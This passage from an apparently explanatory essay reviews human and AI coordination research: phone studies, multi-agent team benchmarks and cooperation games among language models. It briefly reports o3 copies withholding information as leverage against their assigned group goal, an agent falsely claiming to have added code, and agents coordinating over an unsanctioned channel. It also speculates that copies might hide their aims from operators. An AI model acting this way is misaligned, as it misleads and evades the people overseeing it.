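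After the cable, the merchants missed fewer trades that both sides would have wanted. They were still competitors and hadn't become friendlier or agreed on a common goal. Better communication led to more deals, as Coase's argument about transaction costs predicts, although both cities already had working exchanges where the merchants could buy and sell.

### Phones and the price of fish

*The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007) found an even larger effect among fishermen in Kerala, in southern India. Before they had phones, they couldn't find out prices while at sea, and they usually had time and fuel to visit only one market. One morning in January 1997, eleven boats at the beach of Badagara found no buyers and dumped their sardines in the sea. At two other beaches within fifteen kilometers, 27 buyers were about to go home without fish. A typical boat could have earned up to 3,400 rupees (about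 $94) more by going to one of those beaches.

Mobile phone companies extended their service along the coast in stages between 1997 and 2001, and it reached 20 to 25 kilometers out to sea. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing crews every week and compared places that had just gained service with places still waiting for it. The table gives the average gap between the highest and lowest prices at five beaches in each region, in rupees per kilogram:

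| Region | Before anyone had service | Service in one region | Service in two regions | Service in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service from 1997 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Service from 1998 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Service from 2000 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 2.6 |

In each region the gap hardly changed until phones arrived, then collapsed. Unsold catches, which had affected 5–8% of crews on an average day, disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by 8% on average and the price of sardines fell by 4%.

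By improving communication, the phones also gave fishermen and buyers more opportunities to cheat each other. Previously, almost every sale was an auction on the beach, with the fish in front of the buyers. With phones, a fisherman could call several buyers and agree on a price while still at sea. He could then hear of a better offer on the way in, or the buyer could find cheaper fish. Jensen mentions in a footnote that both sides very rarely broke these agreements, largely because they needed a good reputation.

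For *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists* (2015), Srinivasan and Burrell returned to the region in 2012 and conducted 80 formal interviews. They found no reason to reject Jensen's result about efficiency, but they argue that it depended on local conditions. In many fishing communities, a fisher borrows from a buyer and must sell to that buyer in return, so learning that prices are higher at another beach doesn't help. In north Kerala, fishers' cooperatives and government-run societies had already invested in equipment and organized auctions, which left fishers freer to choose where to sell.

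They also found that only some people in the trade regularly used phones to check prices. Most used them for many other purposes, including keeping up relationships with trading partners and getting help in emergencies.

Price information has helped less elsewhere. In 2012 Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten reported an experiment in another Indian state, Maharashtra, in which a company texted crop prices to farmers. The service had no significant effect on the prices the farmers received. Information can't help people much if they already have it or can't act on it.

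Phones can also help people choose whom to deal with. Jensen and Miller (2018), in *Market Integration, Demand, and the Growth of Firms*, studied boat builders in Kerala, whose customers had mostly bought locally because they knew little about builders elsewhere. As customers learned more, the best builders grew and the worst went out of business. Prices, adjusted for quality, also fell. Buyers benefited, but the losing builders had been better off when customers knew less. If superintelligences could easily find the best partner anywhere, weaker partners, including humans, might similarly lose business that they now get only because they are nearby.

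### Who makes the decisions in a firm

Easier communication could also affect whether a group acts as many decision-makers or as one. Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen studied this in a 2014 paper on American and European manufacturing firms, which distinguishes technology that makes communication easier from technology that makes it easier to find things out for oneself.

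Suppose a machine develops a fault 20 times a year. Training its operator to deal with the fault costs $1,000 a year. Asking an engineer at head office costs $80 each time, or $1,600 a year, so the firm trains the operator. If a new computer network reduces the cost of each question to $30, asking costs $600 a year, and the firm moves the decision to head office. If new diagnostic software then reduces the cost of training to $400 a year, the firm moves the decision back to the operator.

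The firms with better internal networks tended to give plant managers and workers less freedom to decide, while those with better planning and design software tended to give them more. These correlations don't prove that the technology caused the differences, but both match the theory's predictions.

Superintelligence would presumably reduce both costs, so we can't infer that superintelligent agents would hand every decision to a center. Inside a single building, they might exchange questions and answers so easily that centralizing makes sense. A branch on Mars would probably still decide for itself because of the communication delay. The study also looks at firms, whose owners can tell everyone what to aim for. It therefore helps explain how a group with a recognized authority divides its decisions, but is much less informative about whether separate groups would accept one.

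### Organizing against other people

Communication can help a few companies overcharge their customers, just as it can help eight people look after a lake. Agranov reports that when competing firms in a laboratory market can talk freely, they fix prices at a higher level and earn higher profits, even though each firm could usually earn more by undercutting the others. In one experiment, the firms had to keep talking to keep prices high, because prices tended to fall in rounds when the experimenters didn't allow conversation.

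Outsiders sometimes lose much more than money. In 2013 the political scientists Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach compared areas across Africa, each about 55 kilometers on a side, with and without mobile phone coverage. Organized violence was more likely in areas with coverage, even after they tried several ways to rule out other explanations. They argue that phones help armed groups recruit members, keep them in line and coordinate attacks.

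The African data on violence, however, came largely from news reports. Nils Weidmann later compared press reports from Afghanistan with military records and found that journalists were more likely to hear about an attack where there was phone coverage. Some of the extra violence in these data may therefore be violence that would otherwise have gone unreported.

Weidmann and Jacob Shapiro had found the opposite effect in Iraq. Their 2015 study compared the spread of the country's mobile network between 2004 and 2009 with records of insurgent attacks. Attacks fell as coverage improved, both across whole districts and in the areas around new towers. They attribute this to civilians being able to report insurgents without being seen talking to soldiers. But phones also allowed the military to listen to insurgents' calls, and we can't tell from the decline in attacks alone how much each mattered.

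The two results could both be right. Phones helped armed groups organize, and they also helped civilians and soldiers act against them. In Iraq, a large army was ready to act on a tip, whereas a villager in a remote part of Africa might have had nobody useful to call. This explanation is plausible, but it was devised after the results were known, and the studies differ in their data as well as their countries.

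In a 2020 study of African data from 1998 to 2012, Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei found that phones increased participation in protests during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about. Phones made it easier for people who already had a grievance to gather. In the same way, phones in Kerala helped fishermen find buyers who already wanted their fish, and phones in Iraq helped civilians reach soldiers who already wanted their information. Neither the African nor the Iraqi study suggests that phones led insurgents and governments to want the same things.

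## Whether a capable AI agent still needs partners

A fisherman with a phone still needs someone to buy his fish, but a superintelligence might be able to do everything for itself. It would then have no use for partners, however easily it could reach them. Being better than everyone else at every task would not be enough to make partners useless, because the superintelligence could still gain by leaving some of the work to them.

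### Trading with a slower partner

Suppose A can make 10 X or 10 Y in an hour, B can make 1 X or 4 Y, and A wants equal amounts of both goods. Working alone for an hour, A makes 5 of each. If A instead makes 8 X and 2 Y, then trades 2 X for 4 Y from B, it ends up with 6 of each. B gets 2 X for an hour's work, and would have needed two hours to make them itself.

Both agents gain from trading, even though A makes either good faster. A gives up one Y for each X it makes, while B gives up four. Economists say that A has a comparative advantage in X and B has one in Y. Both would be better off if B traded 4 Y for any amount between 1 X and 4 X, so they still have something to bargain over. Two identical superintelligences would gain nothing from this kind of trade, because each would give up the same number of Y to make an X.

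Trading with B saves A the 12 minutes it would need to make the extra X and Y itself, so A does better alone if finding B, agreeing a price and checking the goods takes A longer than that. If A becomes 100 times as fast while B stays the same, the same trade saves A only about 7 seconds. The trade is as worthwhile as before if A can also place orders and check goods 100 times as fast. But if A has to spend 10 seconds working out what B means, it will stop buying from B.

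B's upkeep matters too. Suppose the electricity that runs B could instead run a copy of A, which would make 10 Y an hour, while B can sell A only 4. If B owns the electricity and A respects B's ownership, B might do better to sell the electricity and stop making Y. If A doesn't respect it, comparative advantage won't stop A from taking the electricity.

A might also want partners for reasons unrelated to what each is good at. Two agents can finish a large job sooner than one, and an agent on Mars can repair a machine there without waiting for instructions from Earth. In both cases A could use copies of itself, so it might never have to deal with anyone who has different goals. The copies would still have to coordinate with each other.

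Using several agents is harder to avoid when they have separate owners. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) discuss large software projects in which thousands of people might each send their own agent to make changes, a situation they call "multi-agent by necessity". A single very capable agent could do all the work only if somebody first collected everyone's requests for it. That would be slow and would leave the whole project dependent on one agent, and the owners might not want to hand over their requests.

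### What a fair comparison looks like

Researchers have compared teams of AI agents with one agent doing the same work alone. None of the models tested is close to superintelligent, so the experiments can show how teamwork fails, but not how often it would fail among agents far better at planning, explaining and checking.

Teams of agents can easily look better than they are because they use more computing. Five agents that each answer a question twice make ten calls to a language model. If they beat one agent that answers once, the improvement may come from their discussion or just from the extra computing. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example from an earlier study of debate. A single agent that answered once was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote of the same five agents' answers from before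 the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate used extra computing and lowered accuracy.

The same preprint examines nine published studies. A team beat a single agent's one answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those advantages disappeared when the researchers let the single agent answer several times and combined its answers. The team stayed ahead in the other 70, although it may still have used more computing in some of them.

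Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if all the agents have the same information, their messages can't add any. Discussion may still help agents that haven't worked out everything their information implies, but a single agent could use the same computing time to think for longer. A perfect reasoner would gain only from agents that have seen something it hasn't, though it could gain a great deal from them, as in the XOR example, where each agent saw only one of the bits. A superintelligence might therefore value partners mainly for what they have observed and hardly at all for their advice.

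Current models often fail to use such information even when they have it. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with an openly available model, agents that held different pieces of the evidence debated a four-choice question and did worse than random guessing.

### Outgrowing the team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, tested 260 configurations to find out when a team of agents is worth having. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Some configurations had one agent working alone. The others had teams organized in one of four ways: the agents worked separately and the system combined their results; an "orchestrator" agent assigned and checked the others' work; the agents debated as equals; or the agents had an orchestrator and could also talk to each other.

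A preprint with the same authors and design, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), appears to describe the same study in more detail. It reports the following average success rates:

| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
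| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides into separate parts. One agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short sequence of steps, each dependent on the last. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the object. A team might assign one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but each job takes only a moment and the agent doing the crafting could do both. Since every configuration was allowed about the same total amount of reasoning, whatever agents used on messages left less for the task.

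Larger teams used up this budget quickly. A single agent needed about 7 rounds of reasoning per task, while teams with an orchestrator needed about 28. Extrapolating from smaller teams, Kim and colleagues predict that a team of ten would need about 157. They acknowledge that sharing internal states instead of text might reduce this overhead.

In a small test on web research, teams with an orchestrator and a mix of stronger and weaker models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than similar teams made up entirely of the stronger model. This resembles A's decision to stop buying from B, except that the teams' design forced the stronger agents to work with weaker ones whether or not it was worthwhile.

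The study's best-known finding is that once a single agent can solve about 45% of a set of tasks, adding more agents is unlikely to help. This rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases, which covered the software and command-line tasks.

The threshold is much less precise than it sounds. It is one estimated effect divided by another, and the data are compatible with the numerator being zero or negative. Each of the 16 test cases had only 20 tasks, and the model behind the threshold had already used data from all of them. The averages in the table also include exceptions. Agents that debated did slightly better than a single agent at office work, where the single agent solved 63% of tasks, and teams with an orchestrator did worse at command-line tasks, where the single agent solved only 34%. Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as a practical rule for choosing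 a design, not a universal principle.

Teams add less when the single agent scores higher, and part of this pattern is unavoidable. An agent that solves 95% of tasks leaves a team at most 5 percentage points to gain. And if a single agent scores badly by chance, a team will look better by comparison.

There may also be a real effect, because agents can talk each other out of correct answers. *PACE* includes a simple model of this. Suppose that in each round of discussion, 30% of the agents that are wrong change to the right answer and 20% of those that are right change to a wrong one. If 40% of agents start out right, 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50% are right after one round. If 80% start out right, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% are right after one round. In both cases the share moves toward

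0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%,

so discussion helps agents that start below 60% and harms those that start above it. More capable agents have more correct answers to lose. But the model assumes that their ability to recognize a good argument stays the same. If agents never gave up a correct answer, the 20% would become zero, the threshold would rise to 100%, and discussion could never make them less accurate.

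Even if the 45% rule were exact, it would mean only that very capable agents stop needing partners for tasks they already do fairly well. A superintelligence that could solve every task in the study alone might try harder ones, such as designing a new industry or settling another solar system, and its chance of succeeding alone might again be below 45%.

### A customer service team

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule in a different setting, where agents helped simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Either one agent handled the whole conversation or a team of three shared the work. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the company's database, and a third advised on company policy.

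Across about 7,950 conversations, the teams did much worse than the single agent, with a success rate 28 percentage points lower on average in the main analysis. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted that a team would help, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. Without a limit on how much the agents could write, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

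These results are better evidence about one badly coordinated team than about teams in general. The orchestrator had to plan without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a version that addressed this but didn't run it in the full experiment. The simulated customer also mattered. In a case where the team and the single agent had tied, the team came out 10 points ahead when a different model played the customer. The six models were also small or cheap, such as GPT-5-mini, so the experiment doesn't show how a team of the strongest models would have done.

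### Two agents changing the same program

Software projects are a natural test of teamwork because people already divide this kind of work and a computer can check the result. *CooperBench* has 652 tasks based on 12 real projects. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. The features are compatible, but adding them usually requires changing the same parts of the code. Each agent sees only its own assignment and works on its own copy, but they can exchange messages at any time. The system then combines the copies and tests both features.

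Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features itself. On 46 of the tasks, adding more agents lowered the success rate from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicts when the system merged the two copies of the code but didn't significantly increase the success rate. Agents that announced a plan in their first message ran into a conflict 29% of the time, compared with 52% for those that didn't. But the agents mostly discussed which lines each would edit and said too little about what the code should do. In one task, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use, and the combined program failed.

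The researchers examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing and its partner carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at a particular point in the code and later said it had. Its partner relied on this check, which was missing from the combined program. The partner couldn't have found out in time because it had no access to the other agent's copy. The agents in this experiment had nothing to gain by breaking promises, but they would still have benefited from a way to verify them.

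GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are old models by late 2026, but newer models still have the problem. Mediratta and colleagues tested three newer openly available models on 155 similar tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of them. In one example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants it sorted in descending order. A program can easily do both, but each agent may replace the same line with one that does only what its own developer asked for.

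They call such tasks "contradictory", although a good solution satisfies both developers. In "complementary" tasks, the agents write separate pieces of code that have to fit together. Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both developers at these rates:

| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
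| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, each told the other's request and asked to satisfy both | 56% | 83% |

Letting the agents send messages made little difference, even though they could have shared their requests that way. They did much better when the researchers gave each agent both requests and asked it to satisfy both developers. This is a bit like merging, since the agents then had the same goal from the beginning. But agents with different owners may not get such an instruction, and an owner might object if their agent spent time on somebody else's request.

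Some agents agreed on a correct design, but then each left it to the other to combine the code. When agents took turns, letting them see the history of earlier edits raised the share of turns in which an agent overwrote most of the previous agent's work from 15% to 30%. Agents often treated their predecessor's changes as mistakes.

Taking turns worked well and cost about the same as working at the same time. But it gives up speed, the main advantage of parallel work. With a hundred agents, each might have to wait for the other 99.

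### Rules for agent teams

Human programmers coordinate by talking and by following rules about who may change what, who has to review it and which tests it must pass. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a team of agents develop rules like these. When something goes wrong, an agent can propose a rule, such as requiring another agent to review any change to code that other parts of the program rely on. If the proposal is approved, the system assigns the responsibility and can block work that doesn't comply.

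On 47 CooperBench tasks, a pair of agents organized this way solved 28, while a single agent running on the same model solved 26. A difference of two tasks could easily be luck, so this doesn't show that the pair was better, but the pair solved far more than half as many tasks as the single agent.

Du and colleagues also report that, after they excluded 183 tasks from the full benchmark as broken, their system solved 371 of the remaining 469, or 79%. If nobody could have solved those 183, the highest possible score in the original study would have been 72%, so its figure of 25% may understate how capable the pairs were. This affects the comparison with a single agent less, since the single agent faced the same tasks.

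In a larger experiment, they gave ten bigger software jobs to three models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.6. Here the teams beat the single agent:

| Arrangement | Requirements fully met | Tokens used per job |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8% | 3.4 million |
| Eight agents that share and review work | 16% | 45.2 million |
| A team in which software chooses each agent's next action | 14% | 4.3 million |
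| The same team with rules that the system applies | 20% | 7.3 million |

The eight agents in the second row used 13 times as many tokens as the single agent, so their advantage might come from the extra computing. The team in the third row used about a quarter more tokens than the single agent and still met more of the requirements, although the margins of error overlap. A team may be worth the extra computing on jobs this large, even if it isn't on smaller ones.

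The researchers then replaced the agents with new ones that had no memory of the earlier work. The new agents' programs behaved correctly in 25% of tests when the agents received no rules from their predecessors, 35% when they received their predecessors' rules as written text, and 41% when the system also applied those rules automatically. In the lake experiments, enforcement helped people resist the temptation to take too much. These agents had no such temptation, but enforcement may have helped them by catching steps they would otherwise have skipped.

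This makes it less clear what agents lack. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes Diyi Yang, CooperBench's senior author, as calling social intelligence the key bottleneck. Du and colleagues' results suggest that good institutions can partly make up for a lack of it. Superintelligent agents would presumably have much better social intelligence than GPT-5. They might need fewer rules to avoid misunderstandings, and could also write better ones.

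### When helping costs nothing

Failures like these could happen because agents are unable or unwilling to work together. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a game to distinguish the two causes. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each starts with different pieces of information and has two tasks at a time, each of which requires four pieces. Agents can see who has which piece and ask for it. The sender loses nothing by sending a piece and keeps a copy. The researchers tell all the agents to maximize the group's total revenue.

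The best strategy is simple. An agent asks for everything it needs, sends whatever others ask for, and submits each task as soon as it is ready. A program that does this completes about 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many, while o3-mini, a less capable model, completed 50% as many.

The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, the agents mainly had to decide whether to answer them, so a low score suggests unwillingness. When software answered all the requests, the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a low score suggests incompetence. Some of the scores, as percentages of the best strategy's result, were:

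| Model | Normal game | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1 mini played the game badly even when it got every piece of information it requested. o3 played almost perfectly when it didn't need help from other copies of itself, which suggests that those copies were withholding information. In its written reasoning, o3 often treated information as something to bargain with, and one copy called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". About 39% of o3's recorded thoughts mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

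The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. In the normal game it answered about 95% of requests, which doesn't look like unwillingness, but its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. If better requests were the only change, the score should have risen. Perhaps the agents behaved differently when they received far more requests than usual. Whatever the reason, the test doesn't separate unwillingness from incompetence as cleanly as intended.

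The title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less also goes beyond the data. General capability was almost unrelated to performance in the game across the eight models studied, though eight are too few to rule out a relationship. All eight are old by late 2026.

A small incentive made o3 more helpful. When the researchers paid the sender a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece it shared, o3 completed almost three times as many tasks. Telling GPT-5 mini the best strategy nearly doubled its score. The researchers could make these changes because they controlled the game, knew the best strategy and could pay for help. Two superintelligences with different owners might have no one with authority over both who could do the same.

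More recent agents can coordinate on a large scale without anyone arranging it. In August 2026, the AI evaluation organization METR reported that hundreds of agents had coordinated over an unsanctioned channel.

Greater intelligence should help agents that ask for the wrong pieces or misunderstand their partners, but not necessarily agents that don't want to share. The theory of teams assumes that the members have the same goal, but the researchers could only tell the copies of o3 what goal to have. Someone who runs a thousand copies of a superintelligence would have the same problem, and the copies might be much better at hiding what they want.

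## How AI agents behave when their interests conflict

The copies of o3 often didn't help each other, even though they could have done so without giving anything up. In a social dilemma, the helper does give something up, so a capable agent has a better reason to refuse. Experiments in which language models meet only once give little evidence that a sufficiently intelligent agent would cooperate anyway because it sees that everyone is worse off if all refuse. But capable models often do cooperate when the rules make it in their own interest.

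### Models that reason before answering

Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, often cooperated less than ordinary ones. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four pairs of models in six economic games. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. In another, the public goods game, four players each decide whether to put their money into a shared fund, which doubles and is then split equally. A player who puts in $100 gets only $50 of it back, but if all four contribute, they all double their money. Over 100 trials of each game, the models cooperated at these rates:

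| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps, because two models can differ in ways other than how much they reason. With 15 steps, its contribution rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to ensure its own self-interest. Some of the drop may come from the content of the steps rather than the extra reasoning.

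In a ten-round version, groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points and groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens each to contribute or keep. In each round, every agent chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or one whose members couldn't. The prompts didn't give the agents a goal.

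Agents running on Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But o3-mini contributed more at its high reasoning setting (12.6 tokens) than at its low one (9.3), although the high figure comes from a single run. In that run, each agent earned about 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so punishments must have caused the loss, much as fines did in the lake experiments when people couldn't talk.

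Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and newer models behave differently.

### Six models and four dilemmas

In *CoopEval* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told every model to maximize its own total points and left out the games' names so that models would be less likely to repeat textbook answers.

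The models played four social dilemmas. The Prisoner's Dilemma had the same payoffs as Tanya and Cinque's, and the public goods game had three players and a fund that grew by half.

In the trust game, an investor who has already put $1 into another player's business decides whether to add $4. The business quadruples whatever it has, and its owner either splits the result or keeps it all. If the investor adds the money and the owner shares, each gets $10. But an owner who keeps everything gets $20, so the investor has good reason not to add the money. If the investor doesn't add it, both end up with $4.

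In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If they name the same number, both get that many points. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2. Both could get 5, but a player who expects a 5 can name 4 and get 6. By the same reasoning, a player who expects a 4 should name 3, and a player who expects a 3 should name 2, so perfectly rational players both name 2 and get 2 points each.

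When the models played each of these games only once, the newer ones almost always defected. These included two that the paper doesn't class as reasoning models, Qwen3-30B (though its prompts asked it to think step by step) and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time. The gap between reasoning and ordinary models had mostly closed because the newer ordinary models had stopped cooperating too. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all new models on text written by reasoning models.

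### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player.

Suppose the same players meet repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Cinque stays silent until Tanya confesses, and then confesses in every later round. A match lasts five rounds on average, so Tanya can expect 5 × 2 = 10 points if she always stays silent. If she confesses from the start, she gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 7 on average. Staying silent earns her more as long as the chance of another round is more than 50%.

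Under reputation, players change partners every round but can see what their new partner did before. In one version, they can also see how that partner's earlier partners behaved. This should help them distinguish a cheat from a player who refused to cooperate with one.

Under mediation, players can let a mediator choose for them, and everyone knows the mediator's plan. Suppose the mediator stays silent for both prisoners if both delegate, but confesses for that prisoner if only one does. If Cinque delegates, Tanya gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by choosing for herself. If he doesn't, delegating gives her the same result as confessing. The mediator's public plan works much like a readable program in a program equilibrium.

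A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose Tanya and Cinque agree that whoever confesses while the other stays silent must pay the other 2. Confessing against a silent partner then yields 3 − 2 = 1, and staying silent against a partner who confesses yields 0 + 2 = 2. Each now gets 2 by staying silent and 1 by confessing, whatever the other does.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation among rational players. Suppose a game has an equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers. With mediation or contracts, the players can get the payoffs of the better outcome in equilibrium. The same is true of repetition and the fuller version of reputation if the chance of another round is high enough. The threats that sustain the better outcome are credible, because carrying them out is in each player's interest if the others do the same. For the simpler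 version of reputation, the paper proves a weaker result, in which the threats need not be credible.

The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under each mechanism, because a player can't gain by being the only one to cooperate or accept a contract. Cheap talk doesn't count as a mechanism in the paper, because players still do better by defecting.

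### What the models did with them

The experiments put each model in every possible combination with the others. For mediation and contracts, each player proposed a mediator or a contract, the players voted, and they played under the winning proposal. The table gives the average payoffs across the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after simulated selection, in which better-scoring models became more common.

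| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The averages combine very different results from different games. When they played repeatedly, the models got 89% of the possible gain in the trust game but only 33% in the public goods game, where a player can't punish one free rider without also hurting the player who contributed.

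Reputation worked badly partly because a good record did little to earn cooperation. The models usually defected against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. More information made things worse, although in theory it should help. A superintelligence could presumably handle a long record better, so this weakness may not last.

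Reputation worked very well in a stag hunt, which the researchers included for comparison. A successful stag hunt earned 5 points, and the models averaged 3.67 in a single hunt and 4.96 with the simpler kind of reputation. A record of past hunts can remove a hunter's doubts about a new partner.

More capable models generally benefited more from the mechanisms. Under mediation, GPT-4o scored 0.24 and Qwen3-30B 0.58, while the other four scored between 0.76 and 0.87. The weaker models often failed to delegate even when the mediator's plan made delegating a good choice. One well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group, so not every player needed to be good at writing contracts.

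Contracts could also divide the gains unequally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude did worse on average than if nobody had contributed, probably because it had agreed to pay the others too much, though its results varied a lot. The contracts solved the social dilemma, but the players still had to bargain over how to divide the gains, and some of them bargained badly.

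### Why selection can help or hurt

The simulated selection represents users switching to models that earn more. It starts with equal numbers of each model and runs for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, selection removed most of the little cooperation there was, but with repetition, mediation or contracts, it made cooperation almost universal.

Suppose half the players in a population always cooperate and half always defect, and they meet at random for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator gets 2 from another cooperator and 0 from a defector, for an average of 1. A defector gets 3 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector, for an average of 2. Defectors therefore spread, and as cooperators disappear, the defectors' average payoff falls toward 1. GPT-4o fared similarly to these cooperators, as its cooperation had mostly benefited the other models.

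Now suppose the cooperators play tit-for-tat and each match lasts five rounds on average:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always confess | Average in a half-and-half population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Always confess | 7 | 5 | 6 |

With repeated play, tit-for-tat players can spread, and their advantage grows as they meet each other more often. But if they start out as less than a quarter of the population, defectors earn more and take over. Mediation and contracts can remove the need for a minimum share of cooperators, because a suitable mediator or contract protects a cooperator from being exploited even once.

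CoopEval's selection process could only choose among six models. It couldn't produce a new model designed to exploit the survivors, though a developer might try to build one.

### Strategies written in advance

An evolutionary study from May 2026 seems to give more reason for optimism about cooperation. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, using three styles of prompt. The models turned the strategies into programs, which played each other for 1,000 rounds. A simulation then started with four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral agents. It repeatedly replaced one agent with a copy of another, with high scorers more likely to be copied, until all twelve had the same attitude.

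The cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, but in four of those 10 it beat the neutral attitude by only one or two percentage points. It doesn't matter much which of the two won, because the neutral strategies also cooperated most of the time. The stronger evidence for cooperation is that the aggressive strategies never won more than 27% of the runs, although a third of the agents started out aggressive.

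This doesn't contradict CoopEval, whose baseline games had only one round. In a 1,000-round match, a player who betrays a tit-for-tat player for the rest of the match gains a little in one round and loses in hundreds of others. The prompts were also different. Zúñiga Bolívar asked for cooperative strategies, so the population contained cooperators from the start, while Tewolde and colleagues told every model to pursue its own points. Finally, Zúñiga Bolívar's programs were fixed before the matches began, and selection acted on attitudes, not on models choosing their moves as they played. When CoopEval combined repeated play with selection, cooperation spread there too.

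Cooperation in Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations was fragile. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed by accident, aggressive strategies won more often in all 12 combinations. Two tit-for-tat players can spend many rounds punishing each other for a single mistake. With mistakes and eight of the twelve agents starting out aggressive, aggressive strategies won 52% to 77% of runs.

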